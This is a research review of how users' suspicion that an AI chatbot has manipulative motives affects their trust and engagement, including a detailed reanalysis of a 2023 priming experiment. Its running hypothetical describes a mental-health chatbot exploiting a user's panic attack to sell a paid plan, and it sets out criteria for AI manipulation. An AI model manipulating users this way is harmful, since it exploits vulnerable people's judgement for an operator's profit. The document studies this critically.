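# Perceived manipulative intent in AI agents: its effect on trust and engagement, and how to tell stated intent from behaviour

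## What do trust, engagement and manipulative intent mean for an AI agent?

Perceived manipulative intent is a user's belief that an AI agent is trying to steer them by hidden or unfair means. An AI agent here means software that converses with people or carries out tasks for them, mostly by running a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). People judge advice partly by the motive behind it, and the motive behind a chatbot's advice is unusually hard to see. A company decides what the system should achieve, the system produces the words, and the user has to judge from those words and from whatever a label, a news story or a friend has said. Psychologists, consumer researchers and computer scientists have all studied parts of this problem, but they define "intent", "trust" and "manipulation" differently.

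Suppose a mental-health chatbot offers a few free sessions a week, and its operator earns money when users buy a paid plan that lifts the limit. A user describes a panic attack, and the chatbot offers a breathing exercise and then recommends the paid plan. Whether the chatbot "meant" to help or to sell depends on which of four meanings of the word is used.

| Term | What it refers to | In the chatbot example |
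|---|---|---|
| Assigned objective | The goal that a developer or operator has instructed or trained the agent to pursue, whether or not users know of it | An instruction to raise the share of free users who upgrade |
| Stated intent | What a developer, a label, an experimenter or the agent itself says the agent is trying to do | A line on the start screen: "Here to support your wellbeing" |
| Behaviour | What the agent says and does, as a transcript or log records it | The recommendation, its wording, and its place right after the panic attack |
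| Perceived intent | The motive a user attributes to the agent | "It wants my money", or "it is worried about me" |

The operator's business model is deliberately left out of the table, because a company that earns its money from subscriptions may still have trained its chatbot only to reduce symptoms. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) propose treating chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives the deploying organisation sets, and say these objectives rarely match users' wellbeing. There is little dispute about who sets the objectives, but how often they conflict with users' interests is an empirical question. The essay cites plans for advertising inside ChatGPT but contains no measurements, and Gulati and Oliver call for research to quantify the gap.

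Any of the four can differ from the others. The start screen may promise support while the chatbot has a hidden instruction to sell upgrades, so that stated intent and assigned objective conflict. The operator may have trained the chatbot to sell, but so badly that the transcripts contain no selling. Conversely, a chatbot with no sales target may produce guilt-laden goodbyes because the human writing it learned from is full of them. And a user who has read that the chatbot is a sales tool may take "How are you sleeping?" as a probe for weak spots, although the same question would appear in an honest consultation. Researchers can create that last situation on purpose with a priming statement, a description of the agent that sets people's expectations before the interaction.

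*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several bases on which an outsider might attribute an intention to an AI system: the aims of its designers, the product or service, or the user, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The list does not include the user's impression of a motive. A court or a philosopher could therefore decide what a chatbot's intention was without establishing what the user believed it was, and the user's belief is what bears on trust.

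### Trust, and the part that suspicion should damage

Most work on trust in AI borrows its vocabulary from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from the risky act that may follow it, and also from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but his employees don't trust him enough to bring him any.

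Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. It fits software poorly, though perhaps it fits chatbots better than other machines. Gulati and Oliver point out that factory operators trust automation for its reliability and seldom see it as having intentions. Fluent and sympathetic conversation, however, encourages people to think that a chatbot "knows" or "cares". Under this definition, a user who regards the chatbot as a kind of calculator may rely on it without trusting it, while a user who confides in it probably does trust it.

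In the same model, trust in a particular party depends on how the truster judges its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives the party influence within some domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the party wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is the truster's belief that the party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, and one sign of it is that the party's actions match its words. Trust also depends on the truster's general readiness to trust others, which matters most before the truster has any information about the party.

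Suspicion of manipulation should lower perceived benevolence first. A user who decides that the chatbot recommended a plan for the operator's sake has changed their mind about whose interests the advice serves. Perceived integrity should fall too if the start screen promised something else. Perceived ability has no obvious reason to fall and could even rise, since the user may conclude that a chatbot that found the right moment to sell is very good at reading people. A single question such as "How much do you trust this chatbot?" can therefore miss the damage, because the answer may reflect the user's unchanged view of its ability and hide a sharp drop in perceived benevolence.

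Some evidence suggests that people make these judgements separately when they deal with AI agents, though it does not yet cover manipulation. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Trust was lowest (3.10 on a five-point scale) when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor, and the wish for the agent to ask first was highest for the same task (4.65). Students objected to actions they had not authorised even when they rated the result a success. The sample is small and narrow, and each measure is a single question.

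Mayer and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that integrity matters most to trust at the start of a relationship, when the truster can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other. If this also holds for chatbots, suspicion about a chatbot's motives would reduce trust more in the third month of use than in the first ten minutes, and a ten-minute laboratory study would understate the effect.

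### Engagement

Engagement means continued use. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they would keep using the agent, or by counting their messages, minutes and return visits. These measures can disagree. After the panic-attack session, a user of the paid-plan chatbot may say they will never open the app again, then open it the next night because the waiting list for a therapist is six months long. Mayer and colleagues point out that coworkers can likewise cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives or when outside controls remove the risk.

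High use is therefore weak evidence of trust, and it may itself be a result of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender system that nudges viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it, even though they are no longer interested. They suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would want to spend on it next month, and have its recommender system take the answer into account. A researcher could also compare the answers with the hours users later spend. A gap would not prove manipulation, since people also depart from their own plans unprompted, but it would show why neither measure can replace the other.

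### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is influence that works by concealment or by exploiting weaknesses in judgement, rather than by giving reasons the person can weigh. The chatbot's sales pitch is persuasion if it explains what the plan costs, what it adds and whom regular sessions tend to help. It is deception if it falsely claims that the free version closes tonight. If the operator locks the user's own mood diary until they pay, that comes close to coercion, which Carroll and colleagues, following earlier philosophical work, describe as leaving a person only one acceptable option. Coercion restricts the person's choices without impairing their judgement.

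On their account, deception is a special case of manipulation, because one can also manipulate with true statements. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can list real, recent crashes. Likewise, the chatbot could wait until the user's mood is at its lowest and then mention, accurately, that some people relapse after they stop. Other cases are harder to classify. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets give smokers no new information and work on their feelings, yet most people would hesitate to call them manipulative.

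To make the notion usable for AI systems, Carroll and colleagues break it into four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so increases the reward, or reduces the loss, that it receives in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world, and the reward. The system has an incentive to control a feature if a path runs from its decision through that feature to its reward. Suppose the operator rewards the chatbot for each upgrade. One path then runs from the chatbot's message to the user's fear of losing support, then to the purchase and the reward, so the chatbot has an incentive to influence that fear. Another, harmless path may run through the user's accurate understanding of the plan. If the operator rewards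 only clinician-rated improvement in symptoms, the link from purchase to reward disappears.

A system may not act on an incentive to manipulate, because training may have been too short, the data too limited or the model too weak. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human text, even when the reward gives no incentive for it, so the whole training set-up matters and not just the objective.

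Intent is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on such incentives. Without some criterion of this kind, a single accidental remark during training would count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about its inner life or moral status and does not excuse its designers. They review attempts to make this precise, including one by Ashton modelled on criminal law. In his account, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. But foresight and benefit depend on the system's model of the world and on what it values, which nobody can read directly from a language model. It is more practical to change the circumstances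 and watch how the system responds. If the chatbot drops its references to relapse once they stop producing upgrades, and finds another line that does produce them, planning becomes the more likely explanation. If the references continue regardless, they look more like a habit from the training data.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The sources disagree about whether manipulation requires it. Carroll and colleagues think it likely does, because someone who knows of the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy because more of it will on average mean more manipulation, but they warn against tying the two too closely. If covertness is necessary, a notice reading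 "this assistant earns us money when you upgrade" could turn the chatbot's pitch into persuasion, provided the user agrees to go on. The definition used here also counts exploiting weak judgement as manipulation, so a pitch that plays on a lonely user's fear of abandonment could remain manipulative even with a candid notice. That seems the better view, since people cannot always resist a pressure they know about.

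Covertness is hard to measure. The obvious method is to ask people whether they noticed an attempt to influence them, but the question may prompt them to say yes.

Judging harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and people can disagree about that baseline. The user who buys the plan in a panic may be better off for having bought it. Treating all deliberate influence as manipulation avoids this disagreement but is too broad, because it would classify a tutoring program as manipulative for arranging mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more.

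### What people do with a suspected motive

Two theories from the psychology of persuasion offer predictions about users who begin to wonder whether an AI agent is manipulating them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) described how people develop knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics and use it to cope with attempts to influence them. This knowledge covers what marketers commonly do and, as Isaac and Calder (2025) put it in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, what people assume marketers hope to accomplish by doing it. Consumers apply it to both the product and the seller.

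Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) explain in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* that a tactic changes meaning once a person recognises it, and that the person may then resist. A user takes "That sounds exhausting" as sympathy until they suspect it is the start of a sales pitch. Based on the model, we would then expect the user to see the chatbot as less benevolent and give less weight to its recommendations, perhaps even the earlier breathing exercise.

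Under the model, persuasion knowledge need not lead to distrust. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) found that when a persuader uses a credible tactic, people who draw on their persuasion knowledge can rate the persuader and the offer more favourably. For example, a user who knows how apps make money might think well of a chatbot that gives the price without being asked and mentions a free alternative. In *Priming skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson argue that many studies have prompted persuasion knowledge with sceptical material, which biases participants towards the sceptical part of what they know. This objection applies with some force to any experiment that introduces a chatbot as manipulative and then records a fall in trust.

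Jack Brehm proposed the theory of psychological reactance in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Tread on Me*, describe it in four steps: a person believes they are free to do something, an event threatens or removes that freedom, the person feels an unpleasant motivation to restore it, and they act on that motivation. They may do the opposite of what a message urged (the boomerang effect) or turn against its source. Even good advice can provoke this reaction, which is stronger when people perceive an intent to persuade or when the language is controlling, such as "must" and "should" instead of "perhaps".

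Persuasion knowledge and reactance can occur separately. If a user learns that the operator set an upgrade target, but the chatbot has only mentioned the plan mildly and in passing, persuasion knowledge predicts that the user will clearly reinterpret the chatbot's past advice. Reactance should be weak as long as the user feels free to ignore the offer. If a chatbot with nothing to sell insists "You must see a doctor today", the user has no bad motive to detect but may still resent the pressure and put off the appointment. When a chatbot presses hard for a purchase, both processes should occur at once, and researchers cannot tell from a drop in sales or trust which one caused it.

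Coping and reactance also affect engagement differently. A user who copes, in Friestad and Wright's sense, can stay, keeping the breathing exercises and ignoring the advertisements. Reactance pushes the user more strongly towards refusing, and possibly towards leaving. Fransen and colleagues propose that worry about deception leads people mainly to contest the message, its source or its tactics, while any motive for resistance can lead them to avoid the persuader altogether. This is a research framework, not a finding about chatbots.

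The user's state of mind could weaken these reactions. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it provoked no more reactance than a supportive message did. If the same holds during a panic attack, users of a mental-health chatbot may be least inclined to resist a pitch when it would do the most harm.

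The questionnaires used to test these predictions can also overlap. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, an online trial with 4,013 participants, measured threat to freedom with four standard items, one of which was "The message tried to manipulate me." It measured reactance separately, through anger and negative thoughts. A correlation between perceived manipulation and perceived threat to freedom may therefore arise partly because participants answered the same question twice.

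## Does a warning about motives change how people judge the same chatbot?

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University tested how much people's opinion of a chatbot depends on what they have heard about its motives (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 2023). They had 310 people talk to a chatbot that offered mental-health support. Each person first read one of three randomly assigned priming statements, which said that the agent had no motives, cared about the user, or was manipulative. Pataranutaporn explained in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* (2023) that the idea came from the placebo effect in medicine. Believing that a chatbot cares might improve a conversation, much as believing in a sugar pill can improve a patient's condition.

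MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes the warning as a statement that the agent had malicious intentions and would try to deceive users. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, people also read that the agent would be friendly only to sell them something, which is similar to the subscription-selling chatbot in the previous section. But the warning combined malice, deception and a commercial interest, so the results cannot show which of them people minded. The "no motives" statement presented the agent as an ordinary text-completion program.

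Of the participants, 160 talked to an agent that ran on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The other 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows hand-written rules. Within each set of participants, all three groups used the same agent. People had up to about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend the agent to a friend. They then chose the motive they thought it had (none, caring, manipulative or malicious, or other) and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

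Both agents are far less capable than the assistants people use today. The groups can still be compared, since each agent was equally weak for all of them, but the effects may differ in size with current assistants. Other studies of expectations have used human operators, sham systems and a commercial companion app, and they complicate the 2023 result more than they confirm it.

### Ratings by the statement people read

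These are the average ratings for the GPT-3 agent. The p-value, from a test of all three groups together, is the probability of differences at least this large if the statements had no effect.

| Measure | Read "no motives" | Read "manipulative" | Read "caring" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 0.0005 |
| You want to talk to the agent again | 3.63 | 3.48 | 4.52 | 0.016 |
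| You would recommend it for a friend | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 | 0.016 |
| The agent is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 0.0004 |
| The agent was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 0.13 |
| Length of the conversation | 45.3 | 41.8 | 43.5 | 0.73 |

People who read the warning rated the agent 0.78 points less trustworthy than people who read that it had no motives, but their wish to talk to it again was only 0.15 points lower. The caring statement raised the wish to talk again more than it raised trust, by 0.89 points compared with 0.54.

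These estimates are imprecise because each group had only a little over fifty people. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect on trust that runs from about −1.5 to just below zero, so the warning probably did lower trust. For the wish to talk again, the interval runs from about −1.0 to +0.7. The experiment therefore cannot establish that people remained just as willing to talk to an agent they trusted less, because a loss of nearly a full point would also fit the data. The caring statement's effect on willingness is clearer, with an interval from about +0.1 to +1.7.

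The account of trust in the previous section implies that a bad motive should damage perceived benevolence but not perceived ability. The ratings partly fit this. Warned users trusted the agent less but found it, if anything, slightly more helpful than the "no motives" group did. But they rated its empathy, the item closest to benevolence, only 0.27 points lower. The warned group clearly stood out only on trustworthiness, which is also the rating closest in meaning to the warning itself. People who have just read that an agent deceives its users may rate it as less trustworthy partly to be consistent with what they read.

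Conversation length did not differ between the groups. Suspicion could still affect engagement in ordinary use, because these participants were recruited to complete an assignment in a session of limited length. Participants who distrust a chatbot they have agreed to evaluate have a reason to continue, and may even probe it harder, while someone at home can close the window after two messages.

The assignment also kept the stakes low. Participants judged the agent on behalf of a friend who might be under stress, and who was imaginary for at least some of them. Some participants talked about their own troubles and others questioned the agent to see what it could do, but neither group was much like people who open an app during a panic attack.

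### Ratings by the motive people perceived

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also grouped the same GPT-3 users by the motive they reported perceiving in the chatbot after the conversation. Average trust was 4.37 among those who perceived no motive, 2.38 among those who perceived a manipulative one and 5.17 among those who perceived a caring one. Their average ratings for wanting to talk again were 3.33, 1.94 and 4.76, respectively. On every rating in the table below, the gap between "manipulative" and "no motives" is wider when users are grouped this way.

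| Measure | "Manipulative" minus "no motives", by statement read | "Manipulative" minus "no motives", by motive perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | −0.78 | −1.99 |
| Want to talk again | −0.15 | −1.39 |
| Recommend for a friend | −0.06 | −1.38 |
| Empathetic | −0.27 | −0.73 |
| Generally helpful | +0.26 | −0.90 |

The right-hand column may not show the true effect of suspicion, because nobody assigned users to perceive manipulation. Some of those who perceived it may have already disliked AI, and would have rated any chatbot poorly and attributed a bad motive to it. The left-hand column shows the same effect, diluted by users who dismissed the warning, only if the users who perceived manipulation were otherwise like the rest.

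Others may have had a worse conversation, since GPT-3 does not give every user the same replies. Users who perceived manipulation agreed more often that the agent said things that did not make sense (3.81, against 2.89 among those who perceived no motive). The warning itself made almost no difference to this rating, which averaged 2.88 in the warned group and 2.89 in the "no motives" group, although with so few people a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The simpler explanation is that some users received muddled replies about a painful subject and concluded that the agent was not there to help them. In that case the poor conversation caused the suspicion, and would have lowered the ratings even without it.

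The questionnaire probably widened the gap as well. In the order Pataranutaporn and colleagues list the questions, people named the agent's motive, explained in writing why they thought it had that motive, and then rated it. Few people who have just explained why an agent is manipulative will then rate it as trustworthy.

The difference of −1.99 therefore describes who distrusts a chatbot. An operator could use it to predict which users are unhappy, but not to estimate how much happier those users would be if they stopped suspecting the agent. Only the −0.78 is based on random assignment, and it measures the effect of reading a warning, whether or not the reader believed it.

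### How many people believed the warning?

Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether most people who read the negative statement believed it. MIT News reports that 44% did, compared with 88% for the caring statement and 79% for the neutral one. Scientific American reports that a majority in all three groups described an experience in line with what the researchers had led them to expect.

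The published averages suggest that both are too high. For the GPT-3 users who perceived manipulation, the average answer to each individual question matches a whole number of sixteenths after rounding, as we would expect if the group had 16 members. The average for trust, 2.38, is 38/16, and the average for talking again, 1.94, is 31/16. The statistics on the tone of the conversations also point to 16 members, since they imply roughly 800 messages from this group, and 16 people with the reported average of 50.38 messages each would have produced 806.

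The same reasoning gives 52 people who read the warning before talking to GPT-3. Even if all 16 suspicious users were among them, only 31% of the warned group would have reported manipulation. For ELIZA, the upper limit is 17 of 47, or 36%. Across both chatbots, at most 33% of warned users chose "manipulative" in the survey, which is the safer figure if belief is defined by that answer. MIT News may have counted belief another way, perhaps from people's written comments, but it does not describe a method.

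On this reconstruction, 78 GPT-3 users perceived a caring motive, although only 54 had read the caring statement. At least 24 people therefore saw the agent as caring after reading that it had no motives or bad ones. MIT News suggests that people may look for the good in an AI as they do in other people. Liu, one of the two lead researchers, instead suggested that a warning to be suspicious leads people to form their own opinion rather than adopt the one in the statement. A third possibility is that the warning led people to expect a sales pitch, and they had good reason to drop their suspicion when none came. Their disbelief would then reflect the evidence more than any generosity towards machines.

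### What the effect on believers might have been

If only some of the warned users believed the warning, its effect on those users may have been larger than the group average. A standard way to estimate the effect on believers is to divide the average effect in the warned group by the share who believed the warning. This works if the warning changes ratings only by making people believe the agent is manipulative, because the average effect then equals the effect on believers multiplied by their share of the group.

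| Share assumed to believe the warning | Implied effect on trust | Implied effect on wanting to talk again |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the MIT News figure) | −1.77 | −0.34 |
| 31% (the most the averages allow) | −2.53 | −0.49 |

For trust, the results fall on either side of −1.99, the difference between the perceived-motive groups. For wanting to talk again, they are between a quarter and a third of the corresponding difference of −1.39. Taken at face value, this would mean that suspicion itself lowers trust, while most of the reluctance to continue comes from something else, such as a dull or muddled conversation.

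I would not put much weight on that conclusion, because several of the assumptions are doubtful.

The weakest assumption is that the warning had no effect on people who did not choose "manipulative" in the survey. Someone can finish a conversation undecided, tick "no motive", and still give a lower trust rating because of what they read half an hour earlier. Liu's remark about people becoming more suspicious in general describes this effect. Dividing by the share of believers would then attribute the whole group's effect to believers alone, making the estimate too large.

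The share should also exclude people who would have suspected manipulation without any warning. If some of the 16 suspicious users had read one of the other two statements, the share that the warning made suspicious is smaller than 31%, and the implied effect is even larger. At a net share of 15%, the implied loss of trust would be 5.2 points. But the "no motives" group averaged 4.59 on a scale that starts at 1, so a typical user had only about 3.6 points to lose, and at least one of the method's assumptions would have to be false. The method also requires that the warning made nobody less suspicious, for example by seeming absurd. Dividing by the share doesn't reduce chance error either. The interval around −0.15 already included both a clear loss and a clear gain, and dividing by 0.31 makes it about three times as wide.

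The average could stay nearly unchanged even if the warning caused strong reactions in both directions. If all 16 users who perceived manipulation had read the warning, the other 36 warned users must have averaged 4.44 for trust and 4.17 for wanting to talk again. Their trust is close to the "no motives" group's 4.59, but their wish to talk again is higher than that group's 3.63. In that case, the 16 would have been put off completely, while the others would have found the agent better than they had feared. The comparison is biased in favour of the 36, because it leaves out the unhappiest warned users but keeps the unhappy users in the other group.

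### The claimed feedback loop

The boldest claim about the experiment is that a user's belief about the agent can be self-fulfilling. MIT News reports that conversations grew more positive over time if users believed the agent was empathetic, and more negative if they believed it was nefarious. Finn, one of the researchers, told ASU News that mistrust leads to deeper mistrust and that trust is very hard to regain after a bad start.

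The proposed mechanism is plausible for a language model, which writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation. A suspicious user writes curt or hostile messages, the model replies more coldly to match, and the user takes the coldness as proof of the motive they were warned about. If such a loop exists, a false warning could make an agent behave worse, and the transcript would then contain real evidence for an invented motive.

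Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for this by scoring the tone of every message with two programs, VADER and TextBlob, which rate text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). They then fitted a straight line to the scores over the course of the conversations. The table shows the change in tone per 100 messages for GPT-3, with the VADER result first. A typical conversation had slightly fewer than 50 messages.

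| Motive the user perceived | Agent's messages | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | −0.18 (p = 0.03); −0.17 (p = 0.001) | −0.22 (p = 0.001); −0.19 (p < 0.001) |
| Caring | +0.10 (p = 0.06); +0.07 (p = 0.04) | 0.00 (p = 0.94); −0.03 (p = 0.35) |
| None | +0.03 (p = 0.64); +0.06 (p = 0.08) | +0.02 (p = 0.73); −0.05 (p = 0.16) |

The tone of both the users and the agent shows a clear trend only in conversations where users perceived manipulation. Where users perceived a caring motive, the agent's tone may have become slightly more positive, but the users' did not. A feedback loop would require both to rise, because the user's growing warmth is supposed to draw more warmth from the agent. Pataranutaporn's statement to Scientific American that the agent ends up "much more positive" when people think it caring is much stronger than these figures support.

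The downward trend among suspicious users could appear without any feedback loop. The analysis groups conversations by a judgement that users made afterwards, and a conversation that went badly for any reason would fall in tone and make the user more likely to report a bad motive. The analysis also appears to treat some 400 messages on each side as separate observations, although they came from only 16 people. Messages within a conversation resemble one another, so the p-values are too small, and two or three bitter exchanges could account for much of the trend. A stronger test would compare the slopes of the three randomly assigned groups.

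There is better evidence for one step in this process, that people think more highly of an AI that tells them pleasant things. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) randomly assigned 238 people to receive favourable or unfavourable made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors. The predictions supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People rated favourable predictions 36% higher for validity and 27% higher for reliability, and the advantage was much the same for all three supposed sources. A chatbot whose replies grew warmer would therefore probably gain credibility whatever the user thought of its motives. Lee's result does not show whether the other step occurs, in which the user's suspicion makes the chatbot's replies less warm.

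The 2023 experiment had only one session, so it also cannot support Finn's point that trust is hard to regain. Testing that would require giving suspicious users a reason to change their minds and seeing whether they did. The paper's abstract, reproduced on MIT Media Lab's project page, makes a more limited claim than the press coverage. It describes the loop only over a short time and includes a call for research on long-term effects.

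### Why the statements made no difference to ELIZA

Among the 150 people who talked to ELIZA, average trust was 1.88 with the "no motives" statement, 2.02 with the warning and 1.83 with the caring statement. Their wish to talk to it again averaged 1.53, 1.38 and 1.31, in the same order. Neither set of differences is distinguishable from chance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that beliefs about motives matter more when the agent is more sophisticated.

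These averages are close to 1, the bottom of the scale, so a warning could not have lowered the wish to talk again by more than about half a point. All 17 ELIZA users who perceived manipulation also gave the lowest possible answer on whether they would recommend the agent to a friend. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of detecting a drop in ratings that a warning might cause for a program like ELIZA.

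The ELIZA test could easily have detected a benefit from the caring statement, since scores in that group had room to rise by more than five points, but it found none. This part of the null result is informative because it shows that a kind description did not improve ratings of an agent that users found repetitive and incoherent (each group's average rating was above 6 out of 7 for both complaints). But ELIZA differs from GPT-3 in quality as well as sophistication, and people might also ignore a caring description of a modern chatbot if it kept repeating itself. We should not infer from two agents that suspicion will do more damage as models improve, though this may be true.

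### What people expect without any statement

Everyone in the 2023 experiment read a statement, so no group had ordinary expectations. The "no motives" group is a poor substitute, because calling an agent a mere text-completion program also sets people's expectations, and probably lowers them.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), participants planned a trip with a travel "bot" that was really a human operator. The operators gave emotionally neutral replies and did not know what each participant had read beforehand. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "toddler", which both suggest warmth. Others read that it was modelled on a "shrewd travel executive" or an "inexperienced teenager", which suggest less warmth. A control group read no description. Before the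 conversation, the control group expected almost as much warmth (3.35 on a five-point scale) as people who read a warm description (3.53), and clearly more than people who read a cold one (2.71).

If users of a mental-health chatbot also assume goodwill unless they hear otherwise, the 2023 experiment's baseline for trust was too low. Relative to ordinary users' trust, the warning would have lowered trust by more than 0.78 points, and the caring statement would have raised it by less than it appeared to. However, Khadpe and colleagues studied travel booking, a different setting, and asked about warmth, which is not the same as an honest motive.

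After the conversation, the warm and cold descriptions no longer produced clearly different ratings of the bot's warmth (3.64 and 3.50), so a short period of use had largely overridden what people had read. The descriptions also didn't affect whether people intended to keep using the service. The warm description did make people more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), and they wrote more to it (about 101 words per conversation against 82). In a separate group who only read a description, the warm one made people more interested in trying the service (2.48 against 1.96). A reputation for bad motives may therefore do more harm among people who haven't yet used an agent than among those who have.

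The caring statement in the 2023 experiment increased people's desire to talk to the chatbot again, but the warm metaphors did not. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. People don't need warmth from a system that books flights, but it is a large part of what they seek from a mental-health companion.

Descriptions of the bot's competence had the opposite effect. People were more inclined to keep using a bot they had expected to be incompetent (4.25) than one they had expected to be expert (3.42), although the operators performed equally well. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Contrast could also explain warned users who were pleasantly surprised. The rival assimilation theory holds that people adjust what they perceive to match their expectations, which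 fits the users whom the warning convinced. Both effects may have occurred in the same group, and they would partly cancel out in its average.

### When a negative description does not take hold

Related research on AI placebos tests whether a description can change how well an AI seems to work when there is no AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch et al., 2022) reports two online experiments that described a system that supposedly adapted to the user. The description raised people's expectations and their opinion of how well they had done, but did not change their error rate.

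In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed up on a screen, and claimed that an AI would adjust the pace to each person's stress level. Half the participants read that the system had improved performance in the past. The other half read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and increased stress. On average, participants still expected to do better with the system switched on. The negative description may have lowered expectations slightly, but the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

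To check whether people had read the description carefully, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to another 90 people online and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who had to answer questions expected less of the system than the others did (4.59 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral), but they were still slightly optimistic. Their expectations fell to neutral on one measure, the number of letters they expected to get right, and were not pessimistic on any. Many participants explained that AI is generally a helpful tool, so this one would be too.

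This bears on how few people believed the warning in 2023. Some participants may have skimmed it, and a comprehension check might have raised the share who believed it. But Kloft and colleagues told people that the system was bad at its job, which contradicts a widespread view of AI, while the 2023 warning was about whose interests the agent served, which many people already have doubts about. The 2023 ratings show the same division, because after the warning people trusted the agent less but did not find it less helpful.

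The two studies also differ in how likely participants were to tell the researchers what they wanted to hear. Kloft and colleagues argue that this cannot explain their result, because people who read a negative description and wanted to please the researchers would have predicted a poor performance, and they did the opposite. That argument does not apply to the 2023 experiment, which gave people a statement about the agent's motive, later asked them what that motive was, and even asked whether the statement had influenced them. A cooperative participant could easily have guessed the purpose. Still, a wish to please cannot fully explain the answers, since more than two-thirds of the warned users declined to call the agent manipulative. The risk is greatest for the trust rating, where the expected answer was most obvious.

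For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at fairs, shops, a museum and university buildings, and had each of them talk for 15 minutes to the same companion on Replika, a commercial app for conversation with AI characters. Half first read that the companion had a deep mind and emotions, and the other half that it was a program without either. Afterwards, those who had read about a mind rated the companion higher on one of two measures, the sense of being in step with it (p = 0.04), but not on the other, whether it could inspire or improve them (p = 0.57).

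It is unclear whether the descriptions changed what people believed. Banks and Li checked participants' first written impressions for signs of a change and found the two groups practically identical (p = 0.75), though many people had said they could not yet tell. Later checks showed differences in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant. The effect on ratings is therefore hard to interpret, and with 23 people in each group it may be chance. The descriptions also concerned whether the companion could feel, not whether it meant well, and a companion that can feel could still be manipulative.

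Banks and Li improved on the 2023 comparison of perceived motives in one way, by asking people before the conversation how far they thought AI in general could think and feel. Those who thought AI had more capacity for feeling later felt more in step with the companion. A bad conversation cannot have caused these beliefs, because people reported them before it began, but whatever inclines a person to see feelings in a machine may also incline them to like it.

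## Does a stated motive change what people do?

Participants in the priming experiment had nothing at stake when they rated their trust in the agent. Choices about money are harder to fake. If someone calls an agent untrustworthy but still hands it their earnings, the rating alone is a misleading guide to how they will treat it.

### How the trust game works

Economists often measure trust with a two-player game, and Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) used a standard version of it in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. A sender and a receiver start with 10 tokens each. The sender transfers any number of their tokens, including none, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then decides how much of their new total, if any, to give back, and the game ends.

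If the sender transfers all 10 tokens, the receiver holds 40. The receiver can then return 20, which leaves both players with twice what they started with, or keep all 40 and leave the sender with none. The sender profits only if the receiver gives back more than a third of the tripled amount, and no rule requires this. The sender is therefore vulnerable to someone they cannot control, as in Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, and the size of the transfer shows how much vulnerability they accept. However, people may also send more because they enjoy a gamble or simply want the receiver to have the money.

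### A selfish AI and a selfish human

Samson and Zaleskiewicz recruited 400 US residents, a sample representative in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose another player from a list of eight letters, then read a short description of that player, which the researchers had assigned at random. The description presented the player as a human or an AI agent with a skill rating of 1 or 10 out of 10 at the game. The player's stated motive also varied, with some described as a "partner" who wants "what's best for you" and others as an "opponent" who wants what is best for themselves. Participants then played one round as the sender.

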